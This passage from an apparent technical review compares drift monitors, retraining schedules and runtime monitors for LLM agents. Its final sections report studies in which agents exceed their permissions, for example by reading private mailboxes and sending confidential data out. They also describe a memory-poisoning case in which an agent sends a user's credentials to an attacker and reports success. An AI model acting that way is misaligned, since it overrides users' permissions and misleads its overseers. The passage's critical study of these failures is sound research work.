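Input monitoring can also show when a test sample no longer matches a hospital's patients, even if it doesn't predict failure. Hospitals often measure performance on a small hand-labelled sample, and Kore and colleagues point out that this sample can become outdated. Suppose a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because those were once the proportions among its patients. The check gives an error rate of 11%. If the proportions among its patients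 reverse, the true error rate rises to 19%, but the check still gives 11%. An input monitor would detect the reversal, so the hospital would know to change its sample.

### The sepsis alerts of 2020

In the same months, a widely used warning system did appear to go wrong. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, provides hospitals with a model that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong et al., 2021) found that total alerts rose as the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

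Long before that study came out, the committee overseeing clinical AI at the University of Michigan Hospital switched the model off because of spurious alerts in April 2020, as Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Many patients now had a fever because of a virus, so a fever was weaker evidence of a bacterial infection than before.

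This case supports label-free monitoring, since anyone could count the alerts without knowing which patients had sepsis. But no one could tell from the count alone which alerts were spurious. COVID-19 made many patients gravely ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been useful. The committee could interpret the rise because its members knew that a new disease was filling the wards. A hospital that saw the same rise without a known cause would have had much less reason to switch the model off.

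### D3M: measuring disagreement

Some newer monitors are designed not to raise an alarm when a shift is harmless. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It looks for new cases on which models that agreed on the old data could disagree.

A lender might train its model only on applicants aged 30 to 60. Many rules fit those applicants almost equally well but may give very different predictions for a 20-year-old. If many 20-year-olds apply, the lender can't determine from the old data which rule is right, so its model is at risk of predicting poorly. An increase in 45-year-old applicants would also shift the inputs, but it wouldn't call for an alarm because the rules still give similar predictions at that age.

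D3M works in three steps:

1. Engineers train the model with a final layer that gives a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single set.
2. They draw batches of normal cases that the model has not trained on. For each batch, D3M samples 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and records the highest share of cases on which any set differs from the model's main predictions. It repeats this for 1,000 batches to learn the normal range.
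3. After release, D3M computes the same number for each new batch. It raises an alarm if the number is above, say, 90% of the normal values.

The last two steps need no labels, and the operator doesn't have to keep the training data after release, which helps when the data are private.

D3M's guarantees hold only if the correct answer for each input stays the same, so they don't cover concept drift. They also apply to an idealised version that searches for the rule that disagrees most with the model, whereas the practical version samples answers according to the model's uncertainty. If the model is confidently wrong about new cases, few of the sampled answers will differ and D3M may give no warning.

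Even the ideal version detects doubt about the model's performance without measuring a loss. Nguyen and colleagues' analysis implies that most shifts will count as harmful when the set of possible rules is very flexible, because some rule that fits the old data will nearly always give different answers from the model on the new data.

The team first tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. They ran a model that diagnoses heart disease on patients from other hospitals, a model that classifies everyday photographs on a newly collected set, and a model that detects cancer in tissue slides on slides from a different hospital. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm. Detectron, an earlier method, also uses disagreement but retrains models during monitoring, and black box shift detection compares the model's outputs.

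| Shift | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Black box shift detection, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% | 46% |
| Photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 87% |

With 200 cases, D3M detected nearly every shift. With 50 cases, it was less reliable than Detectron on two of the three datasets, and its results on heart patients varied widely between training runs.

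These rates are probably higher than an operator would achieve. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well those settings detected the shifts being tested, and an operator can't do that before a shift has happened. They also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on normal data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. An operator could filter runs the same way, because it needs only normal data, but might have to train the model several times.

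All three of those shifts were harmful, so they don't test whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To test that, the team used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on older records and applied it to records from each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance barely fell, and D3M kept its false-alarm rate low while the competing methods raised more alarms. The team then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85, whose death rate was nearly ten times as high. Performance clearly fell, and D3M and the competing methods all detected the change.

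D3M's advantage here was that it raised few false alarms during the harmless shift, which is what operators need most. But this result comes from a single harmless shift in one collection of records. The hospitals treated about 18,000 of these patients in each half of 2018, or some 90 batches of 200, so even a 5% false-alarm rate would mean four or five false alarms every six months.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

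A small number of true labels removes the need to assume what kind of shift has occurred. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels made by a second model. The second model may be wrong, so they use the true labels to measure and correct its errors:

estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, judged by the second model + (true error − error judged by the second model) on labelled cases

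Suppose the second model's labels imply that the deployed model is wrong on 12% of the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, the second model's labels give an error rate of 11%, but the true labels give 15%. The second model's labels therefore underestimate the error rate by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%. Zhang and colleagues also multiply both figures from the second model by a weight η, which they adjust over time so that an inaccurate second model has less effect on the estimate.

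The monitor averages these estimates from the start of monitoring and calculates a lower bound on the true average. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on average error since release > upper bound on normal error + tolerance

If the true average error never exceeds the normal error by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring lasts. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the false-alarm rate per check. However, the team set the limit at 25% in most experiments, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay before an alarm.

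Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee assumption-free because it holds for any kind of shift, including concept drift, and for any second model. It still requires each labelled case to be a random draw from the same population as the unlabelled ones. A hospital that labels only the scans doctors complain about would break this condition, as would a lender that combines today's applications with labels from loans it made a year ago. The method reduces the number of labels an operator needs, but it doesn't shorten the wait for them.

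In the experiments, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The first experiment gradually added noise to photographs. In the second, a language model began receiving harder questions at step 200.

| Test | Average error exceeds the limit | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
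| Harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The extra labels shortened the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm on the noisy photographs during the test. In the second test, a more accurate labelling model led to an earlier alarm, at step 450.

The averaging causes part of the delay. In the second test, the average took 80 steps to exceed the limit after the questions became harder. The delay grows with the length of the record. If a model's error rate rises by ten percentage points after 10,000 normal steps, and the tolerance is two points, the average won't exceed the tolerance for another 2,500 steps, even if the operator knows every true label. Starting a new average each month would shorten the wait, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

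The number of true labels that the second model can replace depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors it reports and the real ones. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply that the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate to

1 − ρ² × N / (N + n)

of its original value. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases, a correlation of 0.5 makes each true label worth about 1.3 labels, and a correlation of 0.8 makes it worth 2.5. The monitor loses some of this gain because the corrected estimates can take a wider range of values, which loosens its bounds.

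### What a label-free alarm justifies

A label-free alarm is good evidence that something has changed, but much weaker evidence that the model is failing. Like a low warning tier, it justifies low-effort responses, such as checking the data pipeline, saving recent cases and asking experts to label a random sample of them. An alarm alone rarely justifies retraining. A stronger response makes sense when staff know of a cause that would plausibly worsen the model's performance, as the Michigan committee did, or when a failure could injure someone before any labels arrive.

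The sample can be fairly small if the suspected fall in performance is large. For a model that normally errs on 5% of cases, the table shows roughly how many new labels an operator needs for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| New error rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40 |
| 10% | 250 |
| 7% | 1,250 |

A radiology department could reread 40 scans in a day or two and learn whether an alarm points to a serious failure. Ruling out a rise to 7% would take 30 times as much work, so the department has to decide in advance how small a fall in performance it wants to detect. A lender can't get labels this way, so it has to rely on earlier signs such as missed first payments, or lend more cautiously until it knows more.

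The absence of an alarm justifies much less. The X-ray detector missed large changes in the patient mix when it had only 500 images, and no input monitor can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Operators therefore need some random labels even when no detector raises an alarm. The CUSUM chart described earlier needs roughly 200 labels to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 10%, which would take about 20 weeks at ten labels a week and about four weeks at 50.

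## Do drift alarms do better than a retraining schedule?

A drift alarm can improve on a retraining schedule by prompting a refit sooner after a harmful change or by avoiding refits while the model still works. Several studies could measure only the benefit of avoiding refits, because their monitors could never trigger one before the schedule did.

### The average wait

Suppose the data change abruptly at a random time and the operator retrains every T days. The next refit is equally likely to fall at any point in the following T days, so on average it comes T/2 days after the change. An alarm that tracks errors has to wait for labels, and then for enough of them to reveal the change. On average, it prompts an earlier refit only if

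label delay + detection delay < T/2

where the detection delay covers only the time needed to collect enough labelled cases.

The CUSUM in the earlier example needs roughly 200 labelled cases to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 10%. With 100 predictions a day and immediate labels, the alarm comes after about two days, while the average wait for the next monthly retraining is 15 days. With 10 predictions a day, the alarm takes about 20 days, so the scheduled retraining usually comes first.

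If labels take 30 days to arrive, the schedule does better under the formula in both cases. That result holds if staff label a fresh batch of cases for each refit, as a radiology department might. But if the refit has to use the same late labels, a scheduled refit in the first 30 days after the change includes no outcomes from after it and so cannot correct for it. The first useful refit then comes 45 days after the change on average, while the alarm comes after 32 days for the busy model and 50 for the quiet one. The label delay adds the same 30 days to both methods, so the comparison is again between the detection delay and T/2.

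An input monitor can raise an alarm sooner, but retraining still has to wait for labels, so the early warning is more useful for failover than for retraining. Even an alarm that tracks errors may come too early for the model to be retrained well, because the operator has only about 200 new cases to train it on.

False alarms reduce the benefit further. One false alarm per 10,000 cases means an unnecessary refit every 100 days for a model that makes 100 predictions a day. For a model that makes 1,000 a day, it means one every ten days, which is more often than the monthly schedule. False alarms do more harm when the budget is limited. If an operator can afford five refits a year and false alarms come at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance that false alarms use up all five refits by mid-year is about 73%. A schedule spreads the same five refits across the year, so a change never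 waits more than about ten weeks.

### A simulation with fixed budgets

Sawan Dasari's preprint *When to Retrain* compares a retraining schedule with two kinds of trigger in 3,933 simulated runs. One trigger retrained the model when its error rate over the last 200 cases passed a threshold, and the other used ADWIN. Each policy could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times. In the main runs, training and releasing a new model took between 11 and 520 cases.

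Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed halfway through. In the gradual version, the old rule blended into the new one over 1,000 cases. In the recurring version, the two rules alternated every 1,000 cases. The table shows accuracy after the change for models that were not updated between refits.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
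|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat ADWIN by 9 percentage points under abrupt drift and 16 under gradual drift. Both triggers did better than the schedule under recurring drift, but even the larger lead, 4.1 points, was not statistically significant.

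The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on two real datasets, one of network traffic and one of loans. On the loan data, it beat ADWIN by only about one point. These results are weaker evidence because Dasari used only three versions of each stream and added artificial drift to them.

When the model also updated itself slightly after every case, none of 54 comparisons between policies met Dasari's standard for a practical difference, which required a gap of more than two points. On the network traffic, these small updates reached about 96% accuracy without any full retraining, compared with 84% for a model that changed only at scheduled retrainings. On the loans, they gained only about one point. The result applies to a simple linear model that receives each correct answer immediately, which isn't possible for a lender's model.

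### Why the triggers lost

The error-threshold trigger used its refits too early. When retraining was fastest, it had none left by the time the change happened.

The choice of threshold explains much of this poor result. Dasari set it at an error rate of 27%, when the normal rate was 23.8%. In a window of 200 cases, chance alone gives the error rate a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points (√(0.238 × 0.762 / 200)). The threshold was therefore only about one standard deviation above normal, and false alarms were almost certain over 5,000 cases. The result is stronger evidence against badly tuned triggers than against triggers in general.

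Slower retraining happened to correct the problem. When each refit took 520 cases, the trigger averaged 3.7 refits before the change and 4.2 after it, because the simulator allowed only one refit at a time. The trigger's accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average. An operator could get the same benefit by setting a minimum interval between refits.

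ADWIN had the opposite problem and signalled too rarely. Under gradual drift it used only 30% of its budget, because the error rate rose too slowly to differ sharply between older and newer cases. Slow retraining also blocked some of its few alarms. When each refit took 520 cases, ADWIN used 23% of its budget across all types of drift.

A retraining schedule also requires that the operator can train and release a model in less time than the interval between refits. With 20 refits in 10,000 cases, one is due every 500 cases. If each takes 520 cases to complete, the operator has to skip every other one and gets only about ten.

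The choice of datasets also favoured retraining. Dasari used a real dataset only if its shift measurably degraded the model, which ruled out a collection of 590,000 payment transactions. In that collection, 190 of 428 features shifted between the first half and the second (p < 0.001), but the model's performance did not consistently fall. The collection is so large that even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

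Scheduled refits are largely wasted on data like these, so a good alarm should save money, but ADWIN did not. Only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, which made the error stream very volatile, and ADWIN used up its budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

### Lower costs on loan records

Rahman and Tabassum studied cost in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, using the 1.35 million loans described earlier. These appear to be the same records Dasari used, since both sets come from the online lender LendingClub, cover 2007 to 2018 and contain about the same number of loans.

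The researchers compared yearly retraining on the previous three years of loans with a rule that checked for drift once a year. The rule recalibrated the model after a moderate shift if its probabilities had become inaccurate, and retrained it after a severe shift. Each retraining cost 5 units and each recalibration cost 1.

| Policy, 2010–2018 | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score | Volatility | Cost |
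|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.029 | 12 |

Lower is better in every column except AUC. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, and the Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. Volatility is the sum of the average absolute yearly changes in AUC and calibration error. The 12 units cover one retraining and two recalibrations only if the initial training also counts as a retraining.

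Rahman and Tabassum write that selective updates can "dominate" retraining at a fixed frequency. In optimisation, one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The claim is true for the two objectives they chose, cost and volatility, but not if accuracy is added, because yearly retraining had better AUC, calibration and Brier scores.

Volatility is also a questionable objective. A model that is equally bad every year has zero volatility, and a refit that improves the model raises it. On a version of the measure that counts only deterioration, yearly retraining scored better than the drift rule (0.014 compared with 0.017). The drift rule's small lead on the main measure is uncertain, because the 95% intervals are nearly identical (0.026–0.069 for the rule and 0.028–0.066 for yearly retraining).

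The rule also benefited from hindsight that a real lender would not have had in 2010. Rahman and Tabassum drew the candidate thresholds from the drift they observed in 2010–2018, tried 69 combinations on the same years, and picked the one with the lowest volatility at a cost of no more than 15 units.

They also didn't test a less frequent schedule, such as retraining in 2010, 2013 and 2016, which would have cost 15 units. The savings may therefore come only from retraining less often, not from the timing. The experiment also can't show whether alarms are faster, because a rule that checks once a year never acts before a yearly refit.

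### Hospital patients in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) report the clearest result in favour of alarms in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. Their monitor needed no labels because it compared the model's recent outputs with older ones, using maximum mean discrepancy.

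Updates triggered by the monitor worked better than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, but the main article does not give the size of the difference. The 0.44 gain in AUC it reports for triggered updates is relative to a model that was never updated, so it is not evidence that they work better than scheduled updates.

That figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to guessing. Yet Subasri and colleagues report AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for five groups of diagnoses in their test data, which also come from 2019 and 2020.

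Triggered updates may have done better than fixed intervals partly because there were fewer of them. The best results came from updating every 120 days on data from the previous 60, but no fixed schedule had an interval longer than 60 days. Over 18 months, a 120-day interval allows four or five updates, compared with nine at 60 days and 78 at one week. Frequent updates may have hurt performance, because the team found that too much training on recent data made the model forget older patterns. The team also appears to have tuned the triggered updates on the same 18 months.

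### A preregistered test

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, set the criteria for success before running the experiment, which prevents a researcher from choosing a flattering measure afterwards. The experiment tested a model that sorted users' messages into five types of request and passed a message to a person when its confidence was too low. The model was meant to be right on at least 95% of the messages it handled alone.

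Each stream contained 9,000 messages. Somewhere between messages 3,000 and 5,000, new topics appeared, the language switched from Portuguese to English, or two pairs of request types swapped labels. Brom's monitoring loop checked a random 5% of the messages that the model handled alone. It retrained the model when there was at least a 99% probability that accuracy had fallen below 95%. The main competing method retrained the model every 3,000 messages.

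Each wrong action carried a penalty of 10 units, and each human review a penalty of 1. Retraining carried no penalty in the main analysis. The last two columns show the share of 500-message periods with accuracy below 95% after the change.

| Change | Cost per message, loop | Cost per message, schedule | Periods below 95%, loop | Periods below 95%, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 0.764 | 0.720 | 86% | 83% |
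| New language | 0.402 | 0.466 | 0% | 26% |
| Swapped labels | 0.825 | 0.806 | 93% | 62% |
| None | 0.433 | 0.482 | – | – |

The loop had to be cheaper than the schedule for at least two of the three changes to succeed, but it was cheaper only for the switch to English. That switch barely harmed the model, so the loop saved money by not refitting it, as it did on streams with no change. When the other two changes made the model worse, the schedule cost less. In a second analysis, Brom charged 50 units for each refit. The schedule then had no detectable advantage after the harmful changes, and the loop's savings in the other cases grew.

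The loop was slow because its audit produced only about 25 labels per 500 messages. Its first refit came a median of 1,924 messages after new topics appeared and 2,792 after labels swapped, compared with an average of 2,000 for the schedule's next refit, at message 6,000. ADWIN, which tracked the same audited errors, never triggered retraining after labels swapped.

The cheapest policy after both harmful changes never retrained the model. It recalculated the confidence threshold every 500 messages, which sent more messages to people when accuracy fell. Accuracy was still below 95% in 37% of periods with new topics and 21% with swapped labels. The policy also needed 302 and 572 human labels per 1,000 messages, compared with 110 and 133 for the loop. Brom treats the comparison as exploratory, but it suggests operators should refer more cases to people soon after harmful drift, however they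 decide when to retrain.

Brom also tested recurring drift, using typing errors that rose and fell every 2,000 messages. The loop and the schedule both cost 0.578 per message, so the triggers' small advantage in Dasari's simulation did not reappear.

### Retraining less often

Studies of malware focus on reducing retraining. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) arranged 23,380 samples from five families of Android malware by date and divided them into batches of 50. They clustered the samples in each pair of neighbouring batches and measured how compact and well separated the clusters were. If this measure changed by more than 0.05 from one pair to the next, they retrained the model.

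Retraining only when the drift trigger fired generally kept accuracy within 1% of that from retraining on every batch, with 256 trainings instead of 423. Mishra and Stamp acknowledge that the trigger could hardly have done better than retraining on every batch. It fired on about 60% of batches, so a fixed schedule of retraining on three batches out of every five might have worked just as well. Each new model learned from labelled samples in the same batch that it then classified, which assumes that labels arrive without delay.

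*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 400 experiments and three detectors. It also reports accuracy comparable to that of periodic retraining, with fewer refits. The two papers share an author and a detector, so the newer one is not fully independent confirmation of the earlier result.

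Valli V and Ji compared timing more directly in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*. After each batch of 200 flights, they used a *contextual bandit*, a method that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward in each situation, to choose whether to update a model that predicts late arrivals. They also tested a schedule that updated the model about as often, which separates the benefit of good timing from that of fewer updates.

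The bandit updated the model on 1.6% of batches and reached an F1 score of 0.207. A schedule that updated it on every tenth batch scored 0.172. Valli V and Ji report that the bandit also beat the matched schedule. But 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting that every flight would be late gives an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than either policy's score. Every policy that updated the model had a balanced accuracy close to 50%, the same as guessing. An operator can learn little about useful models from a ranking of models this weak.

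The test of label delay has the same weakness. When labels arrived up to ten batches late, the bandit's F1 score rose from 0.206 to 0.223. Late labels shouldn't improve a model, so the increase is probably due to chance.

### Combining a schedule with alarms

An operator can retrain the model on a slow schedule and also whenever a drift monitor raises an alarm. Dasari suggests this hybrid but did not test it. A calculation shows why it is attractive.

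In an earlier example, a refit cost $2,000, and a harmful change happened every 50 days on average and cost $500 a day until the next refit. The best fixed schedule, a refit every 20 days, cost $200 a day. Now suppose a monitor detects every change five days after it happens and raises a false alarm every 100 days on average. Refitting after each alarm costs (1/50 + 1/100) × $2,000 = $60 a day, and the five-day delays cost 5 × $500 / 50 = $50 a day, for a total of $110 a day.

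If the monitor misses a change, the harm continues until something else prompts a refit. The table gives approximate daily costs, assuming every refit fully repairs the model.

| Changes missed | Schedule only, every 20 days | Alarms only | Alarms plus a refit every 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $110 | $145 |
| 20% | $200 | $170 | $165 |
| 50% | $200 | $315 | $205 |

The slow schedule adds about $33 a day in costs and limits how long a missed change can do harm. It is worth the money for an operator who doesn't know how many changes the monitor misses.

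The operator has to keep false alarms from using up the scheduled refits. With a budget of eight refits a year, for instance, it could reserve four for the schedule and require at least two weeks between the other four. It could also follow each alarm with two refits, one immediately and another a month later, when more data from after the change is available.

A different hybrid checks for drift on fixed dates and skips retraining if little has changed. Rahman and Tabassum tested policies of this kind, as did Mishra and Stamp. These policies can reduce costs, but they can't respond to drift sooner than a schedule that retrains on the same dates.

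### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Labels | Limits on refits | What the study scores | Alarms compared with the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasari, frozen model | Immediate | 5–20 refits, each taking 11–520 cases in the main runs | Accuracy | Worse under abrupt and gradual drift; no clear difference under recurring drift |
| Dasari, model updated after every case | Immediate | Same budgets, with longer delays in some runs | Accuracy | No practical difference |
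| Rahman and Tabassum | Complete after each year | No cap, but each refit has a cost | Volatility and cost | Cheaper but less accurate |
| Subasri and colleagues | None for alarms; needed for updates | No stated cap | Mainly AUC | Better, by an unstated amount |
| Brom | Random audits and cases passed to people | No cap; refits free in the main analysis | Cost of errors and reviews | Worse after harmful changes, cheaper otherwise |
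| Mishra and Stamp | None for alarms; immediate for refits | No cap | Accuracy and number of refits | Nearly as accurate, with 39% fewer refits |
| Berruz Chungata and colleagues | None for alarms | No stated cap | Accuracy and number of refits | Similar accuracy, fewer refits |
| Valli V and Ji | Up to ten batches late | No cap, but updates reduce the reward | F1 and running time | Higher F1, but from a model close to guessing |

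The studies disagree largely because they score different things. Scoring only accuracy barely penalizes unnecessary refits, so a frequent schedule is hard to beat. An alarm compares better when the score also penalizes each refit, because it can leave a sound model alone. Brom's results show both effects with one model, since the loop lost after the harmful changes and won when there was little to repair. The better policy therefore depends partly on how often changes in the operator's data are harmful.

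Most of the remaining differences in results come from the supply of labels and limits on retraining. Brom's loop had too few labels to react quickly, and the error-threshold trigger in Dasari's simulation used up its allowed refits. More audits could change the first result, and a better threshold could change the second. The Toronto monitor tracked the model's outputs, so it didn't have to wait for labels, but it could miss concept drift.

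An operator can compare drift alarms with a retraining schedule by replaying the last few years of its own records. To make the test fair, it should choose the alarm thresholds using only the earlier years, retrain the model the same number of times under both policies, and use each label only from the date it arrived.

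## Do monitors catch failures before output filters do?

The answer depends on whether a single output can reveal the failure. When it can, as with the excessive drug doses described earlier, a filter can block that output before it does harm. A monitor could hardly act sooner, because nothing was wrong until then. Monitors have a better chance of catching the failure first when an agent takes several steps that each look acceptable but together do damage, or when a model's answers get worse on average but few are clearly wrong.

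### Predicting a violation several steps ahead

Suppose a company's software agent is always in one of three states. It is safe while it works with public files, elevated while it has a confidential file open, and in violation once it has sent confidential data outside the company. A *Markov chain* describes how the agent moves between these states, assuming the next state depends only on the current one.

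| Current state | Next step: safe | Next step: elevated | Next step: violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Elevated | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A violation is permanent, because nobody can unsend the data. From the elevated state, the chance of a violation within two steps is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 16%. From the safe state it is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. The chances within three steps follow from these:

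from safe: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 16% = 4.8%

from elevated: 10% + 0.6 × 16% + 0.3 × 2% = 20.2%

The risk quadruples when the agent opens the file, so a monitor can raise an alarm before there is any forbidden message to block.

Most of these alarms would be false. In a ten-step task that starts in the safe state, about 26% of runs end in a violation, but 89% reach the elevated state. A monitor that stopped the agent in the elevated state would prevent every violation but also stop about 86% of the harmless runs. A filter that recognised the forbidden message would prevent the same violations without stopping any harmless runs.

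### SafetyDrift

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these facts into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. Unlike the agent in the example above, this agent never returns to a lower level. The monitor looks up the chance of a violation within a set number of steps and signals when that chance passes a threshold.

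The researchers wrote 40 office tasks, ten in each of four categories, and had Claude Sonnet carry them out 357 times in a simulated environment. A typical run took about eight steps. By their rules, the agent committed a violation in all of the research and communication runs, 80% of the data-handling runs, and 3–4% of the system administration and debugging runs. In communication tasks, an agent that reached the second-lowest risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps.

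One study compared its monitor with three simpler checks on 72 runs kept out of training. One check flagged risky tools, and the other two used a language model to judge each step.

| Method | Violating runs detected (of 38) | False alarms in harmless runs (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky-tool check | 45% | 56% |
| Language-model judge, current step only | 53% | 38% |
| Language-model judge, with three recent steps | 58% | 47% |
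| SafetyDrift | 95% | 12% |

SafetyDrift raised its alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, compared with about two steps for the judge that saw only the current step. It also took less than a microsecond per step, while the judges took about 0.6 seconds.

The scoring seems to put filters at a disadvantage. Under the paper's rules, every violation involves network access, so a check that flags network tools should flag nearly every violating run. Dhodapkar and Pishori say the check scores low because it can flag only when the agent invokes the dangerous tool, "often too late". They therefore appear to count an alarm on the violating step as a miss. But an action filter checks the email before it is sent, so an alarm on that step is early enough to stop it.

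Much of the monitor's success may also come from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 runs, flagging every data-handling and communication task before it started would have caught 180 of 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms in 20 of 171 harmless runs (12%), about the same as SafetyDrift.

The definition of a violation is also weak. It covers emails sent after the agent reads sensitive data, but the rules don't record whether the agent removed that data first, so some violations may be harmless emails. The monitor tracks risk using the same rules that define violations. A filter that remembered which files the agent had read could apply those rules to the next action and block nearly every violation as the researchers define it.

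More than half of the runs in the collection ended in a violation. If only 1% of runs did so in ordinary use, and SafetyDrift's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one in 13 of its alarms would be correct.

### ProbGuard

Dhodapkar and Pishori name Pro2Guard, since renamed *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), as the work closest to theirs. Engineers choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard learns from recorded runs how combinations of these facts follow one another, and signals when the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

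Wang and Wei tested a monitor on seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and measured its false alarms on safe drives.

| Alarm when the chance of staying safe falls below | Average lead time, by scenario | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01–15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01–23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77–38.66 seconds | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives a lead time of up to 38.66 seconds "at stricter thresholds". At that threshold, ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the alarm did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. The lowest threshold is more useful, but three of its seven lead times were under a second. The shortest, 0.01 seconds, is less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard takes to run its calculation.

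In the household tests, early intervention reduced the number of tasks completed. Without a monitor, an agent built on GPT-4o mini behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed the task in 59%. When ProbGuard stopped the agent at a strict threshold, it prevented 38 unsafe runs per 100, but the agent completed 49 fewer tasks. When ProbGuard instead warned the agent and let it reconsider, it prevented 27 unsafe runs per 100, and the agent completed 12 fewer tasks. A mild response therefore suits an early warning better than a stop, as with the lower warning tiers described earlier.

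Wang and Wei also compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, which checks each action against written rules. They report that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens, but they do not say which system prevented more violations.

### Agents that exceed their permissions

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go beyond what a task permits when nobody is trying to trick them. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a client. The contact record is enough for the task, but the agent also searches private sales records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

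The team tested 13 language models on 648 such tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. The six most capable models completed at least 90% of the tasks and exceeded their permissions in 43–61% of runs. Three Llama models exceeded their permissions in only 3–17% of runs, but completed far fewer tasks.

Cao and colleagues describe this as a stress test, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The team normally kept a task only if trial agents took a shortcut in at least two of eight runs. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, so some tasks may have left the agent little choice. Still, on 86% of the tasks the team analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping.

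The timing of oversteps looks promising for monitors, because agents tended to read too much data 20–50% of the way through a run and to use forbidden tools after the 70% mark. But the correlation between excessive reading and the other types of overstep was only 0.11–0.15, so an early overstep is a poor predictor of a later one.

Each overstep was also a single tool call that the researchers had listed in advance, so an action filter with the same list could have blocked the first overstep. Writing such a list is much harder for everyday work, where the limits depend partly on professional custom.

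A filter that checks only the final answer can miss a harmful sequence of actions. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking agent that retrieves a false record containing an attacker's payment address from its memory. The agent sends the user's credentials to that address and then reports a successful booking. The answer looks normal, although a filter on the payment step could have compared the address with an approved list. OpenAI also discussed monitoring action sequences in a July 2026 statement.

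### Declines in live services

Three company accounts describe declines that reached many users. Each decline came from a faulty update to the company's own system rather than a change in the outside world, but the company still had to notice that answers had become worse.

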